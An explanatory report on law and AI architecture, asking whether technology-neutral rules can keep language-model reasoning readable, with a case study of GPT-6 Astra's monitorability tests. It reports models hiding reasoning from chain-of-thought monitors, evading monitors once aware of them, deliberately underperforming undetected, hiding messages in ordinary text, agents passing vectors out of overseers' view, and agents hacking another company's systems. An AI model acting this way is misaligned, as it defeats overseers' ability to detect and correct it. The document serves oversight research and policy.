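# Can technology-neutral rules protect safety properties that only some AI architectures have?

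## What is the dispute about?

Technology neutrality is the principle that laws should specify what a technology may or may not do and leave engineers free to choose how to build it. Governments have applied it to telephone networks, electronic signatures, energy policy, personal data and, recently, artificial intelligence (AI).

Some safety properties exist only in AI systems with a certain internal design. The main example is readable reasoning. Today's strongest language models work through hard problems by writing out their steps in ordinary text, and people can check that text for signs that a model is about to do something harmful. Other designs would let a model do the same work internally, in numbers that nobody can yet read reliably. The dispute is about whether a law that names no technology can keep reasoning readable, and whether a law that does name a design would end up protecting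 a safeguard that is about to lose its value.

These questions became urgent in September 2026, when the news outlet The Information reported that OpenAI had given its model GPT-6 Astra a new design that could make its reasoning harder to monitor. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) describes the alarm that followed among safety researchers. Lawyers have since joined the debate. In *Suspicious Minds*, an article for the legal publication Lawfare, Winter (2026) argues that advances in capability "cannot come at the expense of AI scrutability".

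### How a model reasons in text

A language model is a program that takes in text and predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. It converts the text into long lists of numbers and passes them through a stack of layers that transform them in sequence. One run through the whole stack is called a forward pass and produces one token. The program then adds that token to the text and runs the stack again.

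A model can do only a limited amount of computation in a single pass. *What is neuralese and why is it bad?* (Linch, 2026), a blog post for general readers, compares the output of a single pass to a snap answer, which is often good when the model only has to recall something but poor for advanced mathematics or programming. The model can do more by using its text as a scratchpad. Suppose a problem takes ten steps, each of which needs the result of the one before, and a single pass has room for four. The model can write the fourth result into the text, and later passes can start from it. The text that a model writes for itself while working towards an answer is called its chain of thought (CoT).

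*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere, explains why this matters for safety. Nearly all leading models use a design called the transformer, in which a result from a late layer can reach an earlier layer only through the written text. A long enough run of dependent steps therefore has to pass through the chain of thought at some point, and by default people can understand what the model writes there. The longest run that can stay out of readable text is called the model's "opaque serial depth".

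A CoT monitor is an automated system, usually another language model, that reads the chain of thought and flags whatever looks harmful. The developer can then block the action, substitute a safer one or look more closely. The method is appealing partly because, in the simplest version of training for reasoning models, developers reward only the final answer, so the chain of thought may contain things that training has removed from the model's output. Korbak and colleagues cite models that wrote "Let's hack" or "Let's sabotage" in their reasoning when they misbehaved. They also call the method imperfect, because a chain of thought is an incomplete record and some dangerous acts may need little reasoning. Monitorability is the broader term for how well an overseer can tell what a model is doing or intends from anything the overseer can observe.

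Much of the dispute depends on the difference between a model's architecture and its training. The architecture is the fixed plan of the computation, meaning the layers and which results feed back into which step. Training sets the numbers inside that plan by repeated trial and correction. Two developers can train the same architecture in different ways and get models that behave quite differently.

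Korbak and colleagues give two reasons to hope that dangerous reasoning will show up in text, one based roughly on architecture and the other on training. The first is that a model may need to write out its reasoning because the task is too long for it otherwise. The second is that a model may tend to write out its reasoning even when it could manage without, but this is a habit from training that further training could weaken. The distinction is not perfectly clean, because a transformer's architecture forces long reasoning through text but does not force that text to be plain English. A model could in principle come to use words with meanings that nobody else can decode.

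An AI system that fed its internal numbers, rather than text, back in for further processing would not need to write out its reasoning. Researchers call this latent reasoning, and its extreme form is nicknamed "neuralese". The need to reason in text is therefore an architecture-bound property, meaning that systems have it only if engineers build them in certain ways.

### What technology neutrality means

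Aisbett, Cheng and Beck (2021), in *Green Industrial Policy and Technology Neutrality*, trace the principle of technology neutrality to American communications law of the 1980s. In 1997 the White House included it in a framework for electronic commerce, writing that rules should "neither require nor assume a particular technology", and the European Union began to adopt it at about the same time. It now appears in the European Commission's guidelines for lawmaking, the General Data Protection Regulation and the Digital Services Act, though Almada, in *Technology neutrality in European Union digital regulation*, finds no consensus about what it means. Reed (2007), in *Taking Sides on Technology Neutrality*, similarly complained that people who call neutrality the proper approach use the word in several different senses. Three of those senses are relevant to AI.

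In one sense, neutrality means regulating effects and leaving the means open. Maxwell and Bourreau (2015), in *Technology Neutrality in Internet, Telecoms and Data Protection Regulation*, give the example of radio interference, where the regulator sets a limit and the company chooses any equipment that stays within it. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) applies this idea to AI law, recommending that legal definitions should describe a system's functions and leave out its methods.

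Neutrality can also mean equal treatment, so that the law does not favour one technology over another. Kamecke and Koerber (2008) read European telecoms law this way. On their account, the regulator may influence the market, but the market decides which technologies succeed. Some scholars limit the duty of equal treatment, and Aisbett and colleagues quote a definition under which it covers only technologies that are "functionally equivalent". Two AI models may give equally good answers while only one reasons in text. Whether they are equivalent depends on whether being readable counts as part of what the model is for.

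The remaining sense concerns wording that lasts. Koops (2006), in *Should ICT Regulation Be Technology-Neutral?*, treats neutrality mainly as a matter of drafting: legislation should be abstract enough to survive changes in technology, but not so abstract that people can no longer tell what it requires. However, a rule can still apply by its wording after it has stopped being effective. A review on the legal site Jotwell quotes Reed on "technology indifference", the attempt to define a rule so that it applies equally well whatever technology people use. Reed also describes a more demanding aim, that rules should continue to apply effectively even after new technologies arrive. For example, a duty to monitor a model's written reasoning would still apply by its wording to a model that wrote almost none, but it would achieve very little.

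A rule can be neutral in one sense but not in another. For example, a law might require that an overseer be able to tell what a model intends. This law would be neutral in the sense of regulating effects, because it sets a result and names no technology. But if only models that reason in text could pass the test, the law would heavily favour them, and someone who understands neutrality as equal treatment could object. Aisbett and colleagues would accept the law under what they call conditional technology neutrality, which requires a policy to support every method capable of reaching its objective but allows the objective itself to carry an implicit bias. A technology-neutral rule usually means one that names no technology and applies alike to all ways of doing a thing.

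### Why lawmakers favour it

The most familiar reason for making rules technology-neutral is that technology changes faster than statutes. In *Designing Innovation-Friendly Regulation*, Meyers and de Streel (2026) argue that rules for digital markets are especially likely to become obsolete or to accidentally favour a particular technical approach. Such rules can lock in the products and market structures that existed when lawmakers wrote them. Meyers and de Streel recommend that regulators generally preserve flexibility and let firms find new ways to comply.

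Regulators can also choose the wrong technology. Maxwell and Bourreau point out that large companies have the resources to lobby for a technical solution that suits them, and that the risk of error is high when technology changes quickly. They conclude that neutral standards matter more as uncertainty about the technology grows. That seems to make neutral standards especially important for AI.

A rule tied to a technique can also easily cover the wrong systems. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) describes how a technical criterion can include harmless systems and leave out harmful ones that use a different method. Companies may then switch methods to escape the rule. The legal scholar Dan Burk calls the resulting products "perverse innovations", which comply with the text of a regulation but defeat its purpose.

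For safety in particular, an open rule leaves room for better safeguards. *From Principles to Rules* (2024), which deals with the most advanced AI, argues that specific rules give companies little incentive to look for new ways of complying, while broad principles encourage them to develop novel safety measures. However, specific rules offer more legal certainty, and broad principles often cost more to enforce.

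These writers all accept that neutrality has drawbacks. In a literature review, *The Benefits and Challenges of Technology Neutral Regulation*, Puhakainen and Väyrynen (2021) found four benefits and seven challenges, though these counts don't show their relative importance. The drawback most relevant to AI is probably the difficulty of verification. An inspector can see whether a factory has installed a required component, but may struggle to establish whether it has achieved a required result. Maxwell and Bourreau accept that outcome-based standards may be unsuitable where compliance is hard to check and the danger is great, and give nuclear power plants as their example.

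Naming a technology also seems to have worked sometimes. Europe required the GSM standard for mobile phones in the 1990s while the United States let several standards compete, and Meyers and de Streel connect Europe's decision with the rise of Nokia and Ericsson. Maxwell and Bourreau leave open whether voluntary standards would have worked as well. The aim of requiring GSM, however, was to build a market rather than to prevent harm.

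### Four kinds of rule

An outcome rule, which lawyers also call a performance standard, sets a result and leaves the means open. An AI example is a bill that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, drafted in 2026. According to a press report relayed in Neely (2026), *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks*, the bill would let the US Commerce Department ask a judge to block the release of a model that posed an imminent risk of 50 or more deaths or a billion dollars in damage. Anthropic had not published the full draft at that point. The reported test does not depend on how the model works inside.

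An architecture rule, or "design standard" in older usage, requires or forbids a way of building a system. Linch calls for regulation "with teeth" against neuralese. Such a law might forbid developers from building models that carry long reasoning from step to step in anything other than readable text.

A management rule requires the developer to have and follow a process for finding and reducing risks. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws for the most powerful models that rely partly on safety frameworks, which are developers' written plans for assessing and limiting severe risks. A management rule can let the developer decide what, if anything, the plan says about architecture.

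Under a disclosure rule, the developer must tell the authorities or the public certain facts. The same three states have also built their laws around transparency and incident reporting. Korbak and colleagues propose a voluntary form of disclosure that is closer to this report's subject. Developers would measure how monitorable their models' chains of thought are and publish the results in the system card, the document that accompanies a new model. Meyers and de Streel class disclosure among the lighter tools of regulation and say that outright bans tend to have the highest compliance costs.

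A legislature that declines to write an architecture rule can still write outcome, management or disclosure rules, all of which can be technology-neutral but don't have to be. For example, a duty to report "serious incidents" is neutral, but a duty to report how often a model reuses its layers within one forward pass is not, because it refers to a specific technology.

### The two arguments

The argument that neutral rules are not enough runs as follows:

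1. The need to reason in readable text exists only in some architectures.
2. Competition pushes developers away from those architectures.
3. A technology-neutral rule treats all architectures alike, and so gives developers no reason to stay.
4. Therefore a technology-neutral rule cannot secure readable reasoning.

The first premise is an engineering claim that rests on the account of the transformer given above. The premise about competition is economic. Hashim reports that reusing layers within a forward pass, known as recurrent depth, lets a company get more performance out of a smaller and cheaper model but makes its reasoning harder to monitor. The strength of the incentive is less clear for neuralese, the extreme form. Linch, who wants neuralese regulated, wrote in September 2026 that its theoretical benefits had not really been demonstrated. The premise about neutral rules is a legal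 claim about every kind of neutral rule, including an outcome rule that requires monitorability itself.

The argument against architecture rules is shorter:

1. Nobody knows which safeguard will matter most in a few years.
2. An architecture rule fixes today's guess in law.
3. Therefore it may protect the wrong safeguard and block better ones.

Some of the support for this position comes from researchers who also warned about losing readable reasoning. Korbak and colleagues caution that firm commitments to preserve the chain of thought in its current form could get in the way of more effective safety measures. Their example is process supervision, in which developers train the reasoning steps directly rather than rewarding only the final answer. This might make models reason more safely but also make the written reasoning a less faithful guide to what a model is doing. The example shows why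 researchers who value readable reasoning hesitate to make it permanent, but because process supervision is a training method, the example does not show that a better safeguard would need a different architecture.

The two arguments are compatible. Neutral rules might fail to keep reasoning readable, and an architecture rule might keep it readable long after it stops being useful. The argument against neutral rules leaves open how long readable reasoning will be worth having, and the argument against architecture rules leaves open what overseers should rely on until something better exists.

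## Why does readable reasoning depend on a model's architecture?

A transformer with 100 layers processes each token in 100 stages, whether the question is easy or hard. Each stage can do a huge number of computations in parallel, but if a problem needs more than 100 stages in a row, the model has to write out intermediate steps as text.

### Text as working memory

This restriction exists even though a transformer stores its earlier internal results in a cache that later passes can read. *Full-bandwidth Transformer* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) explains that a result from any given layer is available only to the layers above it.

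Suppose a 100-layer model works out something useful at layer 80 while producing its fifth token. When it produces the sixth token, only layers 81 to 100 can read that result, so anything the model builds on it has to fit into those 20 layers. If the model gets as far as layer 90, it has only ten layers left to continue at the seventh token. The layer number only goes up along any route that stays inside the model, so no such route can be longer than 100 layers, even if the model writes a million tokens.

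The written token is the exception, because it enters at the bottom and all 100 layers can work on it. But a token from a vocabulary of 65,536 holds at most 16 bits of information, while the internal state behind it may consist of several thousand numbers. Any information that needs another full round of processing has to be passed on through these tokens, and this usually takes many of them.

Korbak and colleagues call the chain of thought a form of working memory, a store of intermediate results that the model can keep manipulating. Their diagram of the model plots layers against tokens and marks two points connected only by paths through the text, so the model has to write to carry information from one to the other. They use the term "externalized reasoning property" for this need to write combined with the model's default tendency to write intelligibly, which it learns from human text.

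The argument also has a theoretical version. Earlier proofs showed that, without a chain of thought, a transformer of constant depth can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰, roughly those that a circuit can solve in a fixed number of stages however long the input gets. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) builds on these proofs and shows that writing out intermediate steps lets the model solve problems outside this class.

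A problem is "difficult" in the sense used here when each step needs the result of the step before, so doing more in parallel doesn't help. Adding 1,024 numbers is not difficult in this sense, because a circuit can do it in ten rounds by adding the numbers in pairs, then adding the sums in pairs, and so on. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, point out that, under widely believed conjectures, planning a sequence of decisions with partly random outcomes is difficult in this sense. That is suggestive, since planning is what overseers most want to see. But these theorems describe what happens as inputs grow without limit, so they don't settle how much planning a particular 100-layer model can do without writing.

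### Opaque serial depth

Counting layers is fine for intuition, but "layer" has no fixed meaning. Engineers could disagree about whether a normalisation step is a layer, and a new architecture may have nothing that looks like one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind therefore used circuit depth, a measure from complexity theory.

To calculate a model's opaque serial depth, researchers treat its entire run, with every forward pass and every token, as one large circuit of simple operations such as adding or multiplying two numbers. They then mark the points in the circuit that people can read, which for an ordinary model are the tokens. For each readable point, they find the longest path through the circuit that computes it from earlier readable points. The opaque serial depth is the length of the longest of these paths.

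Many different circuits compute the same function, so the definition uses the shallowest one within a size limit. Without the limit, one could replace any model with a huge lookup table, which would be very shallow but useless for understanding how the model reasons. Nobody can find the shallowest circuit for a real model, so the published figures are upper bounds. For Google's open Gemma 3 models, Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated a depth of at most 4,490 operations for the version with 1 billion parameters and 11,662 for the version with 27 billion. The upper bound is therefore only about 2.6 times as high for a model 27 times as large.

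Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, turned this into something closer to an accounting standard. Most of them work at Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation. For a standard transformer they give the approximation

depth ≈ L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

where L is the number of layers, d is how many numbers the model uses to represent each token, S is the length of the text in tokens, and the brackets mean rounding up. The number of layers dominates, because width and text length enter only through their logarithms. Take a model with 100 layers, a width of 8,192 and a text of 131,072 tokens. The bracket comes to 52 + 17 + 17 = 86, and the depth to about 8,600.

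The same imaginary model shows how much the architecture matters:

| Design | Longest run without readable text, in layers | Approximate circuit depth |
|---|---|---|
| 100 layers, writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning | 100 | 8,600 |
| The same, but 50 of the layers run twice | 150 | 12,900 |
| 100 layers, passes internal vectors forward for 1,000 steps | 100,000 | 8,600,000 |

The model in the top row also does up to 100,000 layers of serial work in total, but its work appears as text every 100 layers, while the work of the model in the bottom row never has to appear as text.

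This measure depends on what counts as readable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues left that to the user, but suggested asking either whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning from the marked points, or whether training shaped those points to imitate human writing. Sheffield and colleagues based their standard on the model's training history. They count a point as readable if the model initially learned to produce human-understandable material there, nobody has since added new kinds of output, and nobody has modified the model to treat that output as a different type of data. Ordinary later training doesn't change the classification, even if it turns the chain of thought into gibberish.

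That last feature is deliberate, though it looks odd in a measure meant to protect readability. It lets an outsider work out the depth before training begins, from the architecture and the plans for training and use. Nobody can directly test how readable the reasoning is that early. As a result, though, the measure can't detect a chain of thought that has drifted away from English.

Sheffield and colleagues found that two recent Chinese models, Kimi-K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, have far more depth per layer than other open models. They consider the Kimi figure somewhat worrying but attribute the DeepSeek figure to a flaw in their definition, which fully counts long chains of operations that take very little compute. These discrepancies are small compared with the gap between the top and bottom rows of the table. No open model that reasons in text exceeds a depth of 17,000, and depth in such models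 has grown slowly for years.

### Running the same layers again

The mildest way to raise the depth is recurrent depth, which OpenAI reportedly used in GPT-6 Astra. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues built the best-known public example, described in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (2025). They wanted efficiency and wrote that forcing compute-heavy internal reasoning through a single written token "appears wasteful", whereas safety researchers value written tokens because they make the reasoning visible.

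Their model has 3.5 billion parameters and only eight layers. The first two convert the text into internal numbers, the middle four form a block that can run any number of times, and the last two produce the next token. With 32 loops, its effective depth is 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers. The team varied the number of loops at random during training so that the model would learn to benefit from more of them. Training took three attempts. In one failed run, the model learned not to use the loop and did no better with 32 loops than with one.

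In the successful run, the finished model solved 35% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with 32 loops and none with a single loop. The team also trained a twin model that went through the middle block only once. After training on the same amount of text, the looped model solved 9% of the problems and the twin less than 2%. The relative gap was much smaller on a test that mostly requires recalling scientific facts, where the looped model scored 81% and the twin 73%. These results are consistent with extra depth helping more with chains of steps than with memory.

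The comparison holds the number of parameters and the text constant, but the looped model used far more computation per token. Geiping and colleagues say that it used about as much computation in training as an ordinary model with 32 billion parameters. It also trailed OLMo 2, an ordinary model with 7 billion parameters and five times as much training text, which solved 62% of the same problems. The experiment shows that a model can do useful reasoning in its loops, but it is much weaker evidence that looping is the most efficient way to get a good model.

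*LoopCoder-v2* (2026) lists two drawbacks of looping. Each extra loop is another full pass through the shared layers, so the model takes longer to process each token. A standard cache also stores separate entries for each loop, so memory use grows with the number of loops. These drawbacks put some practical limit on looping, although nobody has established where that limit lies for the largest models.

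One fix for the memory problem makes the safety problem worse. Geiping and colleagues found that their model could overwrite the cache entries from early loops with those from later ones, keeping as few as four per token, with no loss on a conversation benchmark. But then an early loop for a new token can read a late loop's entry for the previous token, so information no longer moves only from lower layers to higher ones. Sheffield and colleagues note that the depth of this variant grows in proportion to the number of tokens. The number of loops per token therefore doesn't determine the depth, and a model like this might run only a few loops per token and still carry a hidden computation across a whole document.

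The number of loops also doesn't depend on the architecture alone. The same trained model can run with four loops or 64, and Geiping and colleagues also let it stop early on easy tokens. Sheffield and colleagues recommend tracking the greatest depth a developer uses in practice. They also observe that looping isn't suspicious in itself, since two runs through 60 layers give about the same depth as one run through 120. But looping makes a large increase in depth easy. They estimate that doubling the depth through looping would equal years of growth in ordinary models.

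### Passing thoughts forward without words

A more radical design passes the model's internal state from one step to the next. In 2024, Hao and colleagues at Meta built Coconut, which feeds the list of numbers from the model's last layer back into the first layer in place of a token. On GPT-2, a small model from 2019, it cut the number of reasoning steps to between a third and a tenth. Each list fed back, called a "continuous thought", adds a full forward pass to the opaque depth, so 1,000 of them make the system 1,000 times as deep.

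Coconut does not write tokens while it reasons, but a design that Wang and colleagues published in August 2026 does. At each step, the model picks a token as usual, combines it with the internal state from the top layer, and feeds the mixture back in. The model still produces ordinary text, but that text is no longer the bottom layer's only input.

Converting a model to this design requires just two additional matrices, and the extra computation at each step is under 1% of a forward pass. A developer can train an ordinary transformer for most of the run and add the feedback near the end. The hard part was keeping the model stable, because the internal state passes through it repeatedly and small errors can build up. Wang and colleagues found that a model trained with only two passes broke down over longer runs. Using three passes in just 3% of the batches fixed this, though they don't know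 exactly why three is enough.

They tested models with 1 billion parameters on up to 400 billion tokens of text. They report that the new models match or approach ordinary ones trained on roughly 1.5 times as many tokens. On GSM8K, after further training to follow instructions, the best version scored 73.1%. An ordinary model trained on the same text scored 68.4%, and one trained on a trillion tokens scored 70.1%. On a programming test, the new design scored higher than the ordinary model trained on the same text but slightly lower than the trillion-token one.

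Some of that advantage comes from extra computation. Because part of the training sends the text through the model several times, the 400-billion-token runs use as much computation as ordinary training on 512 or 600 billion tokens. The design would probably appeal more to a developer short of good text than to one short of chips. Linch's remark that nobody had really demonstrated the benefits of neuralese is therefore a little too strong, although a gain at 1 billion parameters may not hold in models hundreds of times larger.

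Wang and colleagues say that their design adds no serial depth when the model writes an answer, while Sheffield and colleagues class it among the most worrying designs. Both groups are right, because the total length of the computation stays the same, as in the top and bottom rows of the table, but an unbroken path of internal numbers now runs alongside the text. The opaque part of the computation can therefore extend through the entire answer.

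The new models often wrote shorter reasoning, as one would expect if they did some of their reasoning outside the text. The effect was weaker after instruction training, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the models were imitating examples written by ordinary models. If so, length may be an unreliable sign of latent reasoning, because a model could keep writing at the usual length while doing less and less of its reasoning in the text.

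### Latent messages between agents

Developers increasingly run many copies of a model as a team of agents. If the agents exchange written messages, Sheffield and colleagues count the team as no deeper than a single forward pass, because readable text interrupts every path between them. The same is true of an agent that keeps its memories as written notes.

Agents could also exchange internal numbers. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) describes how they might send each other internal vectors, store shared memories as vectors, or receive parts of each other's caches. If agents can read a shared vector memory, process it further and write it back, the computation can continue from one task to the next. Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that the size of the model and the length of the text are not enough to calculate a limit on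 the depth of such a system.

Cache sharing is a harder case for depth, which tracks how long a model can think unobserved. An agent that reads another agent's cache may be doing much the same as when it reads its own, so the longest path hardly grows, even though the two have communicated without a written message. They may not need to think for long to pass on something their overseers would have wanted to see. Redwood Research accepts that depth is an incomplete proxy here and asks companies to disclose separately how their agents communicate.

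### What a low depth can't guarantee

There is decent support for the claim that readable reasoning on hard tasks requires an architecture with low opaque depth, but very little for the claim that low opaque depth makes the written reasoning complete and true. People in the policy debate often conflate the two claims.

AI developers seem to take the need for low depth seriously. In an issue brief, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, advises developers to prefer, all else equal, architectures that need a chain of thought for serial reasoning until interpretability methods offer similar insight. The Forum calls it "plausible" that monitorability depends on this property, which seems about right. Some experiments also support the idea. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite two 2025 studies in which researchers gave models tasks they could do well only with a chain of thought, then tried to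 get the models past a monitor. The models struggled to hide what they were doing while still completing the task.

A deep model may still write its reasoning down, even though it doesn't have to. Korbak and colleagues distinguish this propensity to write from the necessity of writing, and they say it is unclear how much of the misbehaviour that monitors have caught so far was visible for one reason or the other. If most of it was visible because of propensity, switching to a deeper architecture might change little at first, but it would remove the reason to expect that tendency to last once training pushed against it. Only the necessity of writing strictly depends on low depth, and without it a model may still produce readable text, but overseers are relying on its tendency to do so.

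Low depth does not guarantee readable reasoning. The model might use words in a private sense. Korbak and colleagues raise the possibility that a transformer writes out the harmless part of its reasoning because it is long, and keeps the incriminating part inside a single forward pass because it is short. In theory, a transformer can also hide messages in normal-looking text, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect that a model trained specifically to do this would eventually get past a monitor.

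Depth is also only a ceiling on the number of serial steps, and models can get better at using the steps they have. Researchers have trained models to do several steps in one forward pass that they previously wrote out. This doesn't increase depth as Sheffield and colleagues define it, but it shortens the written reasoning. As models improve, fewer tasks will be long enough to require written reasoning, even if no developer changes the architecture. Sheffield and colleagues therefore want developers to report depth alongside direct tests of monitorability and of no-CoT capability, which is what a model can do when it isn't allowed to write out its reasoning.

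### Fixed weights

The value of testing a model before release, like readable reasoning, depends on how engineers build the model. The test results are useful because people then use the same model that the developer tested. Its weights, the numbers set during training, stay the same from one conversation to the next. A model with continual learning would keep changing its weights as it worked, so it could acquire abilities or tendencies after release that it didn't have when the developer tested it.

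Engineers have already built small-scale systems that use test-time training, in which a model updates its own weights while working on a task. Sheffield and colleagues count this as an increase in opaque depth, because the changed weights can carry information from one step to the next without any text. They don't count learning between tasks, which they regard as separate from the model's reasoning. A model that learns between tasks could therefore have low opaque depth and a fully readable chain of thought, but its pre-release tests could still be out of date within weeks.

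The example only partly fits the definition of an architecture-bound property. In test-time training, the updates are part of how the model computes, so adopting it does change the architecture. But a developer could make old test results just as unreliable without changing the architecture, by retraining an ordinary transformer every night on the day's conversations.

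## How much of the loss of readability in 2026 came from architecture?

GPT-6 Astra is the best test so far of the claim that readable reasoning depends on architecture. OpenAI reportedly used a new architecture for the model, and its own tests found the model much harder to monitor than its predecessor. But OpenAI also changed the training data and methods, so the timing alone doesn't show which change was responsible.

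### The report and the reply

The Information reported on 1 September 2026, two days before OpenAI released Astra, that the model used recurrent depth, the reuse of layers within a forward pass. It said this would make Astra and models like it reveal less of their thinking, but acknowledged that the effect might not be a significant problem in Astra itself.

That qualification did little to calm people. Hashim quotes Ryan Greenblatt, a prominent AI safety researcher, who said that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Greenblatt's biggest fear was that OpenAI might keep adding hidden computation to later models until they did nearly all their reasoning in internal numbers. He had just helped investigate a hack by OpenAI's agents into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and he said the investigators had relied heavily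 on the agents' chains of thought.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied within hours. He wrote that the depth of the computation in OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4", a model from 2023. He agreed that CoT monitoring was getting weaker, but for reasons that did not depend on changes in architecture. Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed*, reported that he said OpenAI was committed to keeping its models' chains of thought interpretable. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, points out that Pachocki co-authored the 2025 position paper by Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, which asked developers to report architectural changes of this kind.

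If Pachocki's figure is right, Astra can't be the worst case, a model that passes its internal state from one token to the next, because such a model could be thousands of times deeper than GPT-4. Some of the researchers who had been most alarmed said they were relieved.

The figure is much less informative about smaller changes. Sheffield and colleagues estimate that depth ordinarily takes years to double. A developer could take a model as deep as GPT-4, run every layer twice, and still be within a factor of two of GPT-4's depth. Pachocki also chose a three-year-old model for his comparison, but to explain a drop that happened in 2026, we would want to know how much deeper Astra is than its immediate predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

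### What OpenAI had found before Astra

OpenAI had been measuring monitorability for almost a year by then. *Monitoring monitorability*, a paper the company published in December 2025, argued that for most practical purposes an overseer can work with a chain of thought that reveals misbehaviour, even if it is an incomplete or unfaithful record of the model's computation.

The researchers built three kinds of test. In an intervention test, they change something in the model's environment, for example by adding a hint to a question, and see whether a monitor can tell that the hint affected the answer. A process test uses problems with few possible solutions, such as a mathematics problem that requires a certain theorem, and the monitor must identify which steps the model took. An outcome test uses tasks where the researchers can check independently whether the model cheated, and the monitor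 must judge whether it did. The score combines the share of real cases the monitor catches with the share of innocent cases it doesn't flag, so a monitor can't do well by flagging everything.

Longer chains of thought were easier to monitor, and monitors that read them did far better than monitors that saw only actions. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, a summary for general readers, nevertheless reports a worry among researchers that monitorability might be lost with changes in training and data, or even with continued scaling.

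In March 2026, OpenAI published a study of how often 13 reasoning models followed instructions about how to write their chains of thought. This rate, called CoT controllability, ranged from 0.1% to 15.4%. Models often wrote in their reasoning that they were breaking the instruction, then kept breaking it. OpenAI took these results as an encouraging sign that models might also be unable to disguise their reasoning from a monitor.

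### What changed with Astra

That reassurance lasted about six months, until OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model on 3 September, recorded a "substantial decrease" in CoT monitorability compared with earlier models.

The controllability test contains over 13,000 tasks, each pairing a standard benchmark problem with an instruction about the chain of thought, such as writing only in lowercase or avoiding certain words. Because longer chains are harder to control, OpenAI compared chains of similar length. Among those between 750 and 1,250 tokens, Astra followed the instruction in 60.9% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% and GPT-5.5 Thinking in 1.7%. In one example, the researchers asked Astra a history question and told it to think about anything except the question. Astra filled its chain of thought with a description of a quiet, sunlit room and then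 answered correctly.

Measured in odds (successes per failure), controllability rose about 11-fold from GPT-5.5 Thinking to GPT-5.6 Sol and about eightfold from Sol to Astra. It was therefore already climbing steeply before Astra, the model that reportedly introduced looping. The rise at Astra looks more sudden in these percentages partly because large relative changes look small near zero. Three models are too few for a reliable trend, but these three show no unusual jump when the architecture changed.

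For monitorability itself, OpenAI reused the December 2025 tests and added new ones in which Astra had a reason to hide something. The researchers varied what the monitor could read:

| What the monitor reads | Ordinary tests | Adversarial tests |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought only | Astra is harder to monitor than Sol at most lengths, but the gap narrows as chains get longer | The monitor misses much more once Astra knows about it or has orders to evade it |
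| Actions and outputs only | Astra is easier to monitor than Sol | The monitor catches much more sabotage than one that reads only the chain of thought |
| Both | Astra is harder to monitor than Sol at most lengths | A specialised monitor catches nearly all sabotage, but OpenAI's standard monitor often misses deliberate underperformance |

Most of the gap in the ordinary tests comes from length. Astra writes shorter chains of thought than Sol, sometimes empty ones, and leaves out evidence that the monitor needs. In several tests, the two models look similar when the researchers compare longer chains of equal length. A gap remains in two tests, one about destructive actions and one about health questions. In those tests, something the researchers had planted influenced Astra's answers, but its chain of thought justified them with reasons that appeared independent of what was planted.

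Astra's better score with the action-only monitor partly reflects a real advantage, because in some tests its final answers acknowledged more openly what had influenced them. But in one sabotage test Astra scored better only because it hid confidential figures more clumsily than Sol did, so that result is little evidence that Astra is safer.

The adversarial results vary a lot with the task. In one test, the researchers told Astra to attack a decoy system. A monitor that read only the chain of thought caught every successful attack when nobody had mentioned monitoring, but a substantially smaller share when Astra merely knew about the monitor. A monitor that also saw Astra's actions still caught every attack.

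Deliberate underperformance is harder to catch because a deliberate failure can look like an honest mistake. When researchers told both models to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and avoid detection, the CoT-only monitor caught under 11% of Astra's deliberately wrong answers and nearly 100% of Sol's. OpenAI's standard monitor, which reads everything, caught almost none from either model, so its weakness did not begin with Astra.

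### Thinking without writing

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, measured something closer to the supposed effect of looping. It gave Astra competition mathematics problems and made it answer without a chain of thought. The result is a time horizon, meaning how long humans take on problems that the model solves half the time. According to OpenAI's account of the findings, Astra's time horizon was 30.9 minutes and Sol's was 3.6 minutes.

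That is a little over three doublings in one generation. AISI warned that the estimate might be too high because the problems, or similar ones, may have been in Astra's training data. It also had little time for testing and made no claim about Astra's overall monitorability. But OpenAI found a change in the same direction in its own tests, including on tasks that required an immediate numerical answer, so the model could not write out its working.

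A horizon in minutes doesn't measure serial depth, because a model might solve a half-hour problem in a few steps by recognising the type of problem or by trying many approaches in parallel. An eightfold longer horizon is therefore compatible with Pachocki's statement about depth, but it does mean that Astra can do much more before anything has to appear in text.

Astra still needed written reasoning for longer problems. OpenAI chose mathematics problems that took Astra between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens to solve, and told it to solve them secretly while doing a programming job. Astra solved them, but a monitor with access to everything caught it every time. This is the expected behaviour of a model of limited depth. Astra had to work through the problems in text, and it could not disguise that work. However, the monitor's task was easy because it was looking for irrelevant mathematics. A plan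 that nobody has thought to look for would be harder to recognise.

AISI also found that Astra writes in a more compressed style than Sol or GPT-5.5. Astra's reasoning was generally still understandable, but it contained more phrases with no clear meaning. Some of these would probably make sense to someone who knew the context. This kind of drift can happen in any architecture.

### OpenAI's explanation

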